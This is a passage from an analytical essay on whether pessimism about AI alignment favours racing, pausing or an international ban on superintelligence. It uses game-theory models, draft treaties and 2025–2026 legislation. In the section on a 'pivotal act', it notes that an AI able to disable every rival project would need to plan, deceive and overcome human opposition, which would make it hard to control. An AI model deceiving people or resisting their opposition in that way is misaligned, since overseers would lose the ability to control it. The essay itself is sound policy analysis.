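where s′ is the rival's safety level. Racing makes a state faster. If the states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, one that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time.

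For evenly matched states, the formulas give these limits:

| | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, even if they would prefer that neither did. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other will and to race if it won't (Trust). If C is above 8.9, both states pause (Safe Harmony).

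A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The state that is behind can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If C is 2, it races, but the leader still prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway and do so safely.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although competition still dominates in practice. But a paused state in their model can still win, and its winning never causes a catastrophe, so "pausing" there is more like building slowly and very carefully.

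A pessimist might still assume that slow, careful work would succeed, but put the risk from racing at 95% instead of 15%. With C at 10, each state has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that breaks away to race is almost sure to win, but its payoff falls to about −9.5. Breaking away would be a mistake even if C were zero, because a state that won by racing would keep control only 5% of the time. If the rival is going to race regardless, racing too is better than pausing, but only by about 0.02. These pessimists would therefore be in the Trust situation, with a great deal to gain from mutual restraint and very little to gain from racing when restraint fails.

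### If nobody can succeed, even slowly

Roussel and colleagues don't consider what happens if slow, careful work is hopeless too, but it is easy to alter their game to find out. Suppose that anyone who builds superintelligence causes human extinction, whatever precautions they take. "Holding back" now has to mean not building it. On the scale used earlier, a world without superintelligence is worth 10 and extinction is worth 0:

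| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 for both | 0 for both |
| We race | 0 for both | 0 for both |

For an extreme pessimist, racing never does better than holding back. If both states hold back, neither can gain by starting to race, because doing so would only lead to its own destruction. If one state is certain to race, the other's choice makes no difference.

It is also technically stable for both sides to race, since neither could save itself by stopping alone. But this stability is fragile, because a side loses nothing by holding back even if its rival races. If there is even a 1% chance that the rival will hold back too, holding back is worth 0.1 and racing is worth nothing, so a side needs little trust in its rival to prefer holding back.

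The game leaves out timing, which probably breaks the tie in favor of restraint. Two racers are likely to reach superintelligence sooner than one, and even a certain disaster is better later than sooner. A state that races may gain money or military power from the weaker systems it builds along the way, but that is no reason to continue once the next system would kill everyone.

### A near-zero case

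Most people who are extremely pessimistic about alignment still leave some chance that we could control a superintelligence. Suppose that chance is 2% if we build it and 1% if our rival does. Suppose also that the chance of both sides holding back is 5% if we don't race but 2% if we do, because our racing makes the rival less willing to stop. To favor racing, assume that we always win if we race and the rival doesn't stop.

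If we race, the chance of survival is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 4%.

If we don't, the rival builds superintelligence unless both sides hold back, and the chance is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

In this example, racing doubles the chance of control if somebody builds superintelligence, from 1% to 2%, but it still makes humanity more likely to die out because it lowers the chance of restraint by three percentage points. When all these chances are small, racing improves the odds of survival only if it raises the chance of control by more than it lowers the chance of restraint. To break even here, racing would have to raise the chance of control to just over 4%.

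The effect on restraint stays the same in this table while the chance of control changes:

| Control if we build / if the rival builds | Survival if we race | Survival if we don't | Racing has the higher expected value if controlled AI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 61% | 43% | 0.14 times a world without superintelligence |
| 10% / 5% | 12% | 10% | 0.6 times |
| 2% / 1% | 4% | 6% | 3 times |
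| 0.2% / 0.1% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 30 times |

Someone who cares only about survival should race in the upper two rows and not in the lower two. But the right-hand column also matters, because survival without superintelligence may be worth less than survival with a superintelligence that people control. If controlled superintelligence is worth ten times as much, as in the earlier examples, racing has the higher expected value in the 2% case, even though it makes extinction more likely.

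How much a pessimist should care about winning the race depends on what delay can achieve. If Yudkowsky and Soares think a long delay would eventually give people, say, an 80% chance of control, then mutual restraint is worth about 80% as much as controlled AI, which makes it much better than racing. Yampolskiy doesn't expect delay to help, but he puts the chance of survival at 0.1% or less. At those odds, if our rival's chance of control were half of ours, racing would make sense only if controlled AI were worth at least about 60 times as much as a world without superintelligence. It would have to be worth even more if the two chances were closer. A pessimist has the most reason to race if they think that the odds of control are poor but not hopeless, that the odds will never improve, and that success would be wonderful.

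Nobody has measured how much racing reduces the chance of restraint, and the fall from 5% to 2% is only an example. If racing had no such effect, it would be the better choice in every row. A pessimist should therefore race only if fairly sure that the rival has already decided whether to hold back.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

When a race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find this structure in the view they call AGI Racing, which holds that it is in a powerful country's interest to reach AGI before its competitors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

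Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modeled as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They note that their analysis doesn't require a strong preference for cooperation. In the hopeless case above, the reason to cooperate is even stronger than in a trust dilemma, because a side gains nothing by racing when the other races.

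Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases the chance that opponents will race. In their LessWrong summary, they add that it would raise the risk of nuclear instability and leave safety research less able to help. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. An extreme pessimist doesn't need that last point, because they expect the winner to be dead or powerless anyway. The effect on opponents matters much more, because it made racing the worse choice in the near-zero case.

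Whether the United States and China are already in a race is partly a factual question. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, step 1 of the argument may become true only because people act on it. They also warn that the United States might lose a race it started, and that both countries' fear of a shift in power could lead to war.

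Other models give competitors a reason to race. One from RAND, an American research institute, suggests that countries will still have an incentive to speed up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is, because coming second is so much worse than coming first.

A little algebra shows how the size of a catastrophe can stop mattering. Suppose either side would have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If we get there first, we can expect (1 − p) × (the prize for winning) − p × D. If the rival does, we can expect (1 − p) × (the loser's share) − p × D. The gain from winning is the difference,

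(1 − p) × (prize − loser's share),

and D has dropped out. We face the catastrophe either way, so making it ten times worse doesn't change our choice. But its probability hasn't dropped out. At a 10% risk, winning is worth 90% of the gap between the prize and the loser's share, and at a 99% risk it is worth 1%. So even if the race can't be stopped, an extreme pessimist has little to gain by winning it. The calculation also assumes that if we don't build the AI, the rival will, which is what advocates of restraint deny.

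### Firms that slow down to save their own profits

Companies might show restraint even if they cared only about money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm can race or "pace" itself by slowing down when it gets too far ahead of safety research.

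If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, it is also an equilibrium for both to pace, meaning that they keep pace with safety research. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race and by 2% when both pace. Racing then adds two points of growth, so two equally advanced firms would both do better by pacing if racing carried an average yearly risk of disaster above about 2%. An extreme pessimist who expects disaster within a few years would put the risk far higher.

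The model assumes that safety research makes progress, so it fits Yampolskiy less well than it fits pessimists who believe in delay. If safety never advanced, pacing would mean stopping permanently. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

Some heads of AI companies already talk as if they were in such a game. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange to introduce a related model in which stopping is permanent. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, both stop by the time the risk of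 continuing outweighs the extra profit a firm could make if its rival went no further. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

### When the rival is an optimist

Restraint is stable in the hopeless case because both sides know that building superintelligence means death. If only one side believes this, restraint can fail. Suppose the rival values the outcomes as we do but thinks it has an 80% chance of controlling superintelligence. It expects 80 from building and 10 from holding back, so it builds whether or not we race. We are then in the right-hand column of the table, where our expected value is 0 whatever we do.

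The rival will act on its own estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong, but we use ours to predict what happens next. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, because their model treats losing control as equally bad for both states. They suspect that such differences, and what each side can learn about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

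We usually won't know what the rival believes. Let q be the chance that it shares our pessimism and will hold back if we do, and suppose that racing would end any hope of restraint. If control has a 2% chance when we build and a 1% chance when the rival does, racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth

10q + (1 − q) × 1.

Holding back is better if q, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above 11%. The threshold rises to 20% if we think a superintelligence controlled by the rival would be as bad for us as extinction. Deep pessimism lowers the threshold, but it doesn't make the rival more likely to hold back. If the chances of control are ten times smaller, at 0.2% and 0.1%, the original threshold falls from 11% to 1%. If they are ten times larger, at 20% and 10%, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back.

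Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when each firm fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. An optimist who sees no danger would behave much like this type. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

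Rivals who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to take it. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has argued that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. A commenter on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) objected that people who understand the dynamics equally well can still want different things. Some would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence, while others wouldn't accept a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Another commenter thought most of the disagreement was about facts, such as how bad the world would be if another country won.

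Disagreement about either the odds of controlling AI or the value of controlled AI can cause a race. A rival who agrees that the chance of control is only 2%, but thinks controlled AI is worth a hundred times as much as a world without it, will build AI even if we have stopped for good. Evidence about how AI systems behave might change an optimist's mind, but it will do little to dissuade a rival who already accepts the odds.

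This makes persuasion more valuable to a pessimist than speed. An optimistic rival will race no matter what the pessimist does, but it would have strong reason to stop if it became convinced that nobody can control superintelligence. Racing undermines that message, because a state that says superintelligence will kill everyone while spending heavily to build it first gives its rival good reason to doubt its sincerity. Spending the money on safety research or on monitoring the rival's projects would at least be consistent with the warning.

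### Stopping alone

A company or country may still wonder whether to stop if nobody else will. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer promises to follow its recommendations for the whole industry if others don't.

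Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the world could be less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the "better us than them" argument again, with the same unstated premise that the more careful developer's protections improve the chance of control. If they raise that chance from 1% to 2%, it falls by one percentage point when the developer drops out, but if they make no difference, it doesn't change.

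Stopping alone might also delay superintelligence, depending on who stops. If the leader is six months ahead and the runner-up continues at the same speed, the leader can delay it by about six months by stopping. For someone certain of disaster, that delay is worth about 4 billion life-years to people now alive. If the runner-up stops instead, the date doesn't change unless the leader was hurrying because of the competition. So a pessimist in the lead is in the best position to delay superintelligence by stopping, and has little reason to use that lead to build it first.

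Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can do the work of its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A pessimist who thinks no such argument can ever be made would have to stop anyway. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

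The same reasoning casts doubt on plans to get ahead now and slow down later. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Suppose a company speeds up superintelligence by a year to gain a six-month lead, then spends the whole lead on safety. Superintelligence still arrives six months sooner than it would have. On Amodei's view, better safety work during the delay might make up for the lost time, but someone who thinks the work is hopeless would see nothing that could.

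### Building a limited system in order to stop everyone else

An older idea gives even an extreme pessimist a reason to be first. The winner would build an AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled superintelligence, but limited enough for its makers to control. They would then have time to work on alignment without competition. Yudkowsky calls a step that would secure the world in this way a "pivotal act", and has given destroying all the world's advanced AI chips as a simplified example.

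The plan doesn't contradict the belief that nobody can control a superintelligence, because the AI meant to stop the others would be less capable. But it would have to be capable enough to stop them and still weak enough to be safe, and Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that there is probably no such level of ability. An AI that could disable every rival project in the world would have to plan, deceive and overcome human opposition, and those abilities would also make it hard to control.

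The plan has two further conditions. The makers must build this AI first and resist the temptation to build a more powerful one, and the AI must stop the others without starting a catastrophic war. Suppose each of the three conditions has a one-in-three chance of being met if the ones before it are. The plan then works 3.7% of the time. In the near-zero case, racing needed to give us just over a 4% chance to be better for survival than not racing, so the plan falls slightly short. With even odds at each step, it would work 12.5% of the time and be well worth trying, if nothing else got worse. So the plan isn't obviously foolish, but whether to try it depends on guesses about a kind of AI that nobody has built.

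The worst side effect would probably be the reaction of other countries. A system that can stop all other AI projects can presumably do much else to a rival, and the rival can't know that its makers will use it only to stop AI projects. Rendall and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining such an advantage could make others quick to strike in a crisis. It would also encourage other countries to start their own projects, which they could each describe as defensive. If five countries each try to build a system that stops the other four, there will be five attempts to reach the dangerous level of ability, and the least careful country may get there first.

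Governments can try to stop a rival project without advanced AI of their own. They could threaten to sabotage or destroy its data centers. Fudenberg and Koh note that several writers have suggested such threats as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The threats could lead to war if one side misjudges what the other is building, but a government doesn't have to win the race first to carry them out.

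## Whether pessimism requires a pause

If people have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence, and little to gain by building it first, the obvious alternative is to stop everyone from building it. The argument goes like this:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence soon with present methods, the result will almost certainly be disaster.
2. The world without superintelligence is worth keeping.
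3. An attempt to stop everyone has a reasonable chance of holding.
4. Enforcing the halt would be less dangerous than the disaster it is meant to prevent.
5. So governments should stop everyone from building it.

Extreme pessimism supplies only step 1. Steps 2 to 4 are about how good life is without superintelligence, what governments can agree on and how they would enforce it.

### What advocates of a halt propose

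Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. The ban would have no end date, and the eventual way out would be to make some people intelligent enough to build a superintelligence safely. This could involve genetic engineering, or scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. One advantage of this approach is that a regulator may find it very hard to judge whether a new AI system is safe, but fairly easy to see whether an experiment has made people smarter.

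Their institute took a long time to reach this position. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence leads to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. By the end of 2020, Soares had written that its latest research program had "largely failed". Early in 2024 the institute announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

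The announcement gave two reasons: the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a United States Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). The institute still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research would remain the institute's greater strength in the long run. A reader predicted that the institute would fail to influence governments and would discourage technical researchers.

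The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the institute shows what a ban might involve. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train a new model even on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

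Inspectors would enforce the limits through the chips, which are expensive, specialized and hard to make. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts some research, because better algorithms could make models more capable without more computation. The United States and China would lead the coalition, sanction countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

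### Public support and legislation

On October 22, 2025, celebrities, scientists and politicians called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Their one-sentence statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says the ban should be "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement's website has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

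The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also polled Americans. About 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown it to be safe or controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and only 5% favored fast, unregulated development, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. These results don't show that most Americans are extreme pessimists. A person who puts the risk at 5% could agree that developers should prove superintelligence is safe before building it. People can also support a ban in a survey without caring enough to change their vote.

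Legislators in two countries had proposed bans by late 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, and some reckless violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the bill would also forbid "AI building AI".

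Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and one of the bill's sponsors wanted to make it a priority from the first day, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it. Landes also notes that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centers passed with restrictions, though voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

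In September, the British Labour politician Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralizing or evading the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills without government support rarely become law, and this one is unlikely to make much further progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

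An international ban was further away. Trump told the United Nations in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. But the American and Chinese governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A notification system is a much smaller commitment than a treaty that closes data centers, but both would require the two governments to trust each other.

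### How likely a halt must be to work

Steps 3 and 4 are matters of degree, so it helps to work out how good a halt's chances must be. Count human survival as 1 and ruin as 0, which makes a world without superintelligence as good as one with a superintelligence that people control. As before, c is the chance of control if people simply build and h is the chance that an attempted halt holds. Let d be the chance of control if the halt fails. The attempt makes survival more likely if

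h + (1 − h) × d > c,

which rearranges to

h > (c − d)/(1 − d).

Suppose a failed halt cuts the chance of control by half, from c to d. If c is 1%, attempting the halt is worthwhile if its chance of holding is more than about 0.5%. If c is 50%, that chance must be better than one in three.

| Chance of control if people simply build | Halt must be likelier than this if failure halves that chance | Halt must be likelier than this if failure destroys it |
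|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, a failed halt leaves no chance of control, and the bar is c. So if only survival counts and enforcement is harmless, people should attempt a halt whenever it is more likely to hold than a superintelligence is to be controllable. This is the best argument for a halt from extreme pessimism. A pessimist who puts c at 1% can have reason to attempt a treaty even if they think it will almost certainly fail and that its failure would eliminate any remaining chance of control.

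The calculation depends on step 2, however. A halt that holds might be worth only a tenth as much as controlled superintelligence, because people would go on dying of old age, or because humanity would have only a one in ten chance of avoiding some other catastrophe without a superintelligence to protect it. In that case, with c at 1% and a failed halt cutting it in half, a halt would need a 5.3% chance of holding to match building at once, up from 0.5%. If a halt that holds is worth only a hundredth as much, even one that was certain to hold would be no better than building at once.

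### The danger of enforcement

A ban is hard to enforce without threatening those who break it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments may have to disable a forbidden data center, by force if nothing else works. If its owner has nuclear weapons, using force could lead to nuclear war.

Let w be the chance that enforcing the halt starts a war that kills everyone. An attempted halt then gives humanity a chance of survival of

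(1 − w) × [h + (1 − h) × d].

Assuming again that failure halves the chance of control, the halt must be likelier to hold than these figures:

| Chance that enforcement causes such a war | Control has a 50% chance | Control has a 1% chance | Control has a 1% chance, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 34% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 56% | 0.8% | 12% |
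| 50% | 100% | 1.5% | 35% |

For a moderate with c at 50%, a serious risk of war makes the attempt much harder to justify. It matters little to an extreme pessimist who cares only about survival. With c at 1%, a 10% risk of war raises the chance of success needed to justify the attempt only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the pessimist would accept a war risk about sixteen times as large as the chance that the halt works. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die anyway sees little to lose, so other people have good reason to be nervous about letting that person decide.

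Counting only survival treats a war this year and an AI disaster in ten years as equally bad. The right-hand column corrects this by counting years of life. It assumes that people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, that an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone ten years from now, and that war would kill everyone immediately. War would then take ten years of life even from people whom AI would later have killed. On these assumptions, a 10% risk of war raises the bar to 4.3%, and a 50% risk raises it to 35%. Most wars would not kill everyone. If a war killed one person in ten and made no difference to AI development afterwards, the loss in years of life would be about a tenth as large.

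w depends mostly on who agrees to the ban. If the United States tried to impose one on an unwilling China, the risk could be considerable. If both led the coalition, as Scher and colleagues propose, they would be enforcing the ban mainly against much weaker countries. Their draft supports each government's own efforts to check the other's compliance, which should make an attack based on a false suspicion less likely. The calculation should include only the risk of war that the ban adds, since an uncontrolled race could also start a war.

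### Pessimism about governments

The most common way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to be as pessimistic about governments as about AI. If nobody can stop the race, h is zero, and trying to stop it has side effects but no benefit. Trump's speech and the fate of earlier calls for restraint give this view plenty of support. Many people think that aligning AI and stopping the race are both hopeless because companies and politicians will always put their short-term interests first.

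But "almost certain to fail" is not pessimistic enough. With c at 1% and no risk of war, the pessimist has to put the halt's chance below about half a percent. That requires more than 99.5% confidence about what dozens of governments will do after events that haven't happened. It's hard to see how anyone could be that confident. Yudkowsky's institute was surprised by how receptive politicians became in 2023, and three years later legislators in two countries had proposed bans. A bill in committee isn't a treaty, but it is evidence against treating h as zero.

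Governments have given up dangerous technologies before. A convention against biological weapons came into force in 1975, and most countries reject human cloning. These precedents are only partly encouraging for a pause on AI. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program, and neither biological weapons nor human cloning was expected to be nearly as profitable as advanced AI. A ban on superintelligence also fails if anyone builds it, while a biological weapons treaty can still do a lot of good if one country cheats. But thousands of specialized chips and the power stations to run them are harder to hide than a laboratory.

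Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, h depends partly on what people say about it. A minister who hears from every expert that a treaty is impossible will not put much effort into one. Advocates of a halt therefore ask people who doubt that it will happen to say at least that it would be a good idea. The request is reasonable because someone can honestly believe that governments should stop while expecting that they won't.

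Even if halting AI development would be better than simply continuing it, an individual might do more good by working on something else. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares prefer many smaller measures, including safety research and slower automation of AI research, and worry that demands for a ban drive away potential supporters. One critic describes a wealthy person who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but refused because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI.

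How much this matters depends on c. Suppose a package of smaller measures would double the odds of control, and a campaign would raise a treaty's chance of holding from 2% to 4%. With c at 1%, the measures add about one percentage point to the chance of survival and the campaign adds about two. With c at 50%, the measures add almost 17 points and the campaign adds only one. So an extreme pessimist has a better reason than a moderate to work on a treaty, provided the treaty isn't even less likely to succeed than the research.

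### How long a halt must last

If developers pause for five years and then resume with the same methods and the same 1% chance of controlling AI, people now alive will have gained some years of life, but humanity will be no more likely to survive. A pause can help prevent extinction only if something changes while it lasts.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, makes a similar objection to the AI companies' proposals to slow down. Miotti thinks that approaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the threat. That is right if alignment is impossible, or if researchers would learn nothing useful in the extra time. If alignment is possible but slow, a slower pace helps, and a long halt would help more.

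These two kinds of pessimism need halts of very different lengths. If people can solve alignment in fifty years, they need a ban that lasts for fifty years. If Yampolskiy is right and nobody can ever control a superintelligence, they need a ban that lasts forever. The chance of either depends on how likely the ban is to break down each year:

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Average duration |
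|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 100 years |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 20 years |
| 10% | 7% | 0.5% | 10 years |

Suppose that after fifty years of research, people would have an 80% chance of controlling AI. A ban with a 1% yearly chance of breakdown would give humanity about a 48% chance of survival, and one with a 5% yearly chance would give it about 6%. If control is impossible, both bans eventually end in disaster, though the first would delay it by a century on average, which is far better than no delay. To save humanity permanently in that case, a ban would have to become more secure over time. If its yearly chance of breakdown started at 1% and halved every ten years, it would have about an 87% chance of lasting forever. But progress in computing makes a ban harder to enforce, because each generation of chips makes it easier to build a forbidden system in secret.

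The plan to create more intelligent people would also take time, since a child conceived with altered genes next year would need about 25 years to become a researcher. It isn't obviously safe, either. When the institute announced its change of strategy, a reader objected that a person copied into a computer and made superintelligent might accidentally wipe out everyone else, however kind they were. Another suggested enhancing many people gradually, so that none gained too much power over the rest, but added that if even this had little chance of working, alignment looked hopeless too, and a temporary pause would only delay the end.

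The October 2025 statement does not say how long a ban should last. Its conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus and public support, so a signatory who expects researchers to succeed in thirty years can read it as a long pause. If Yampolskiy is right, no honest consensus will ever form, and the ban would be permanent. This ambiguity broadens the coalition, but its members would probably disagree about whether to lift the ban when some scientists first announced that they had a safe design.

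### A pause without extreme pessimism

Much milder pessimism can justify a pause. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify a halt. They point out that governments already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They add that a halt would guard against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who aren't worried about misalignment might support one too.

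Two supporters of the American bill expressed different degrees of pessimism. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Cerón Uribe's statement is compatible with thinking a good outcome is at least as likely as a bad one.

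The case for a pause is different when the odds are good, though. Suppose that c is 90%, that a successful pause would raise it to 99%, and that a failed one would lower it to 89%. The pause is then worth attempting if it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If a failed pause would instead lower c to 85%, it needs a 36% chance. The optimist therefore must care a lot about side effects, and wants a pause only because it makes the later attempt safer. An extreme pessimist has much less reason to worry about side effects or about whether the pause makes the later attempt safer. If the optimist also counts the people who would die of old age during the pause, as in Bostrom's timing model, only a short pause may be worth it.

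### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. In the first kind, the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. For an extreme pessimist, that ending is the main drawback, since a lead of a few months gives too little time to solve a problem that may take decades.

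A government can also impose a moratorium on the companies in its own country. This can last longer, but Bostrom thinks it brings more risk of bureaucracy, of military AI projects that escape the rules and of leaders using AI to seize power. He would worry less about a moratorium that officials adopted for practical reasons than about one that grew out of a popular movement against AI, because a movement might make the idea of superintelligence taboo. A government could instead allow superintelligence once it meets safety standards. He considers this better in theory, but thinks the standards would be hard to define precisely. The American bill combines a moratorium of this kind with a permanent ban. On its own, the bill would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

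Only an international prohibition could last long enough for an extreme pessimist. Bostrom thinks that a prohibition with good verification and no exception for the military might avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium. It would increase others, especially the risk that humanity gives up superintelligence forever, since no country could continue development. He also describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle. That would suit someone who expects a few months of safety work to help, but for an extreme pessimist its main value might be as practice for a longer halt.

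### Ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He also notes that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by leading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative. Which of the dangers should worry an extreme pessimist depends on whether they make control less likely, make a later halt less likely or hurt people directly.

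Several of the risks of a pause mainly reduce the chance of control. Research may move underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. An exception for national security may shift research to the military, where there is less outside scrutiny. Badly designed rules may keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that developers can suddenly build far more powerful systems when it ends, a problem known as an overhang.

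For someone who puts the chance of control at 1%, these dangers can together lower that chance by at most one percentage point, though they could do more harm by making the disaster arrive sooner. The draft treaty is designed to address most of them by covering every country, restricting research into algorithms and tracking new chips from the factory. The research limits are meant to prevent some of the overhang, but they are probably also the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't observe people thinking about algorithms the way they can count chips.

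Pausing, or campaigning for a pause, can make a later halt less likely, and this danger matters much more to a pessimist. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another. If campaigners predict a catastrophe and none arrives, people may ignore them the next time. A campaign could also turn violent, provoke AI companies into playing down the risks, or convince governments that AI is important enough to compete harder for.

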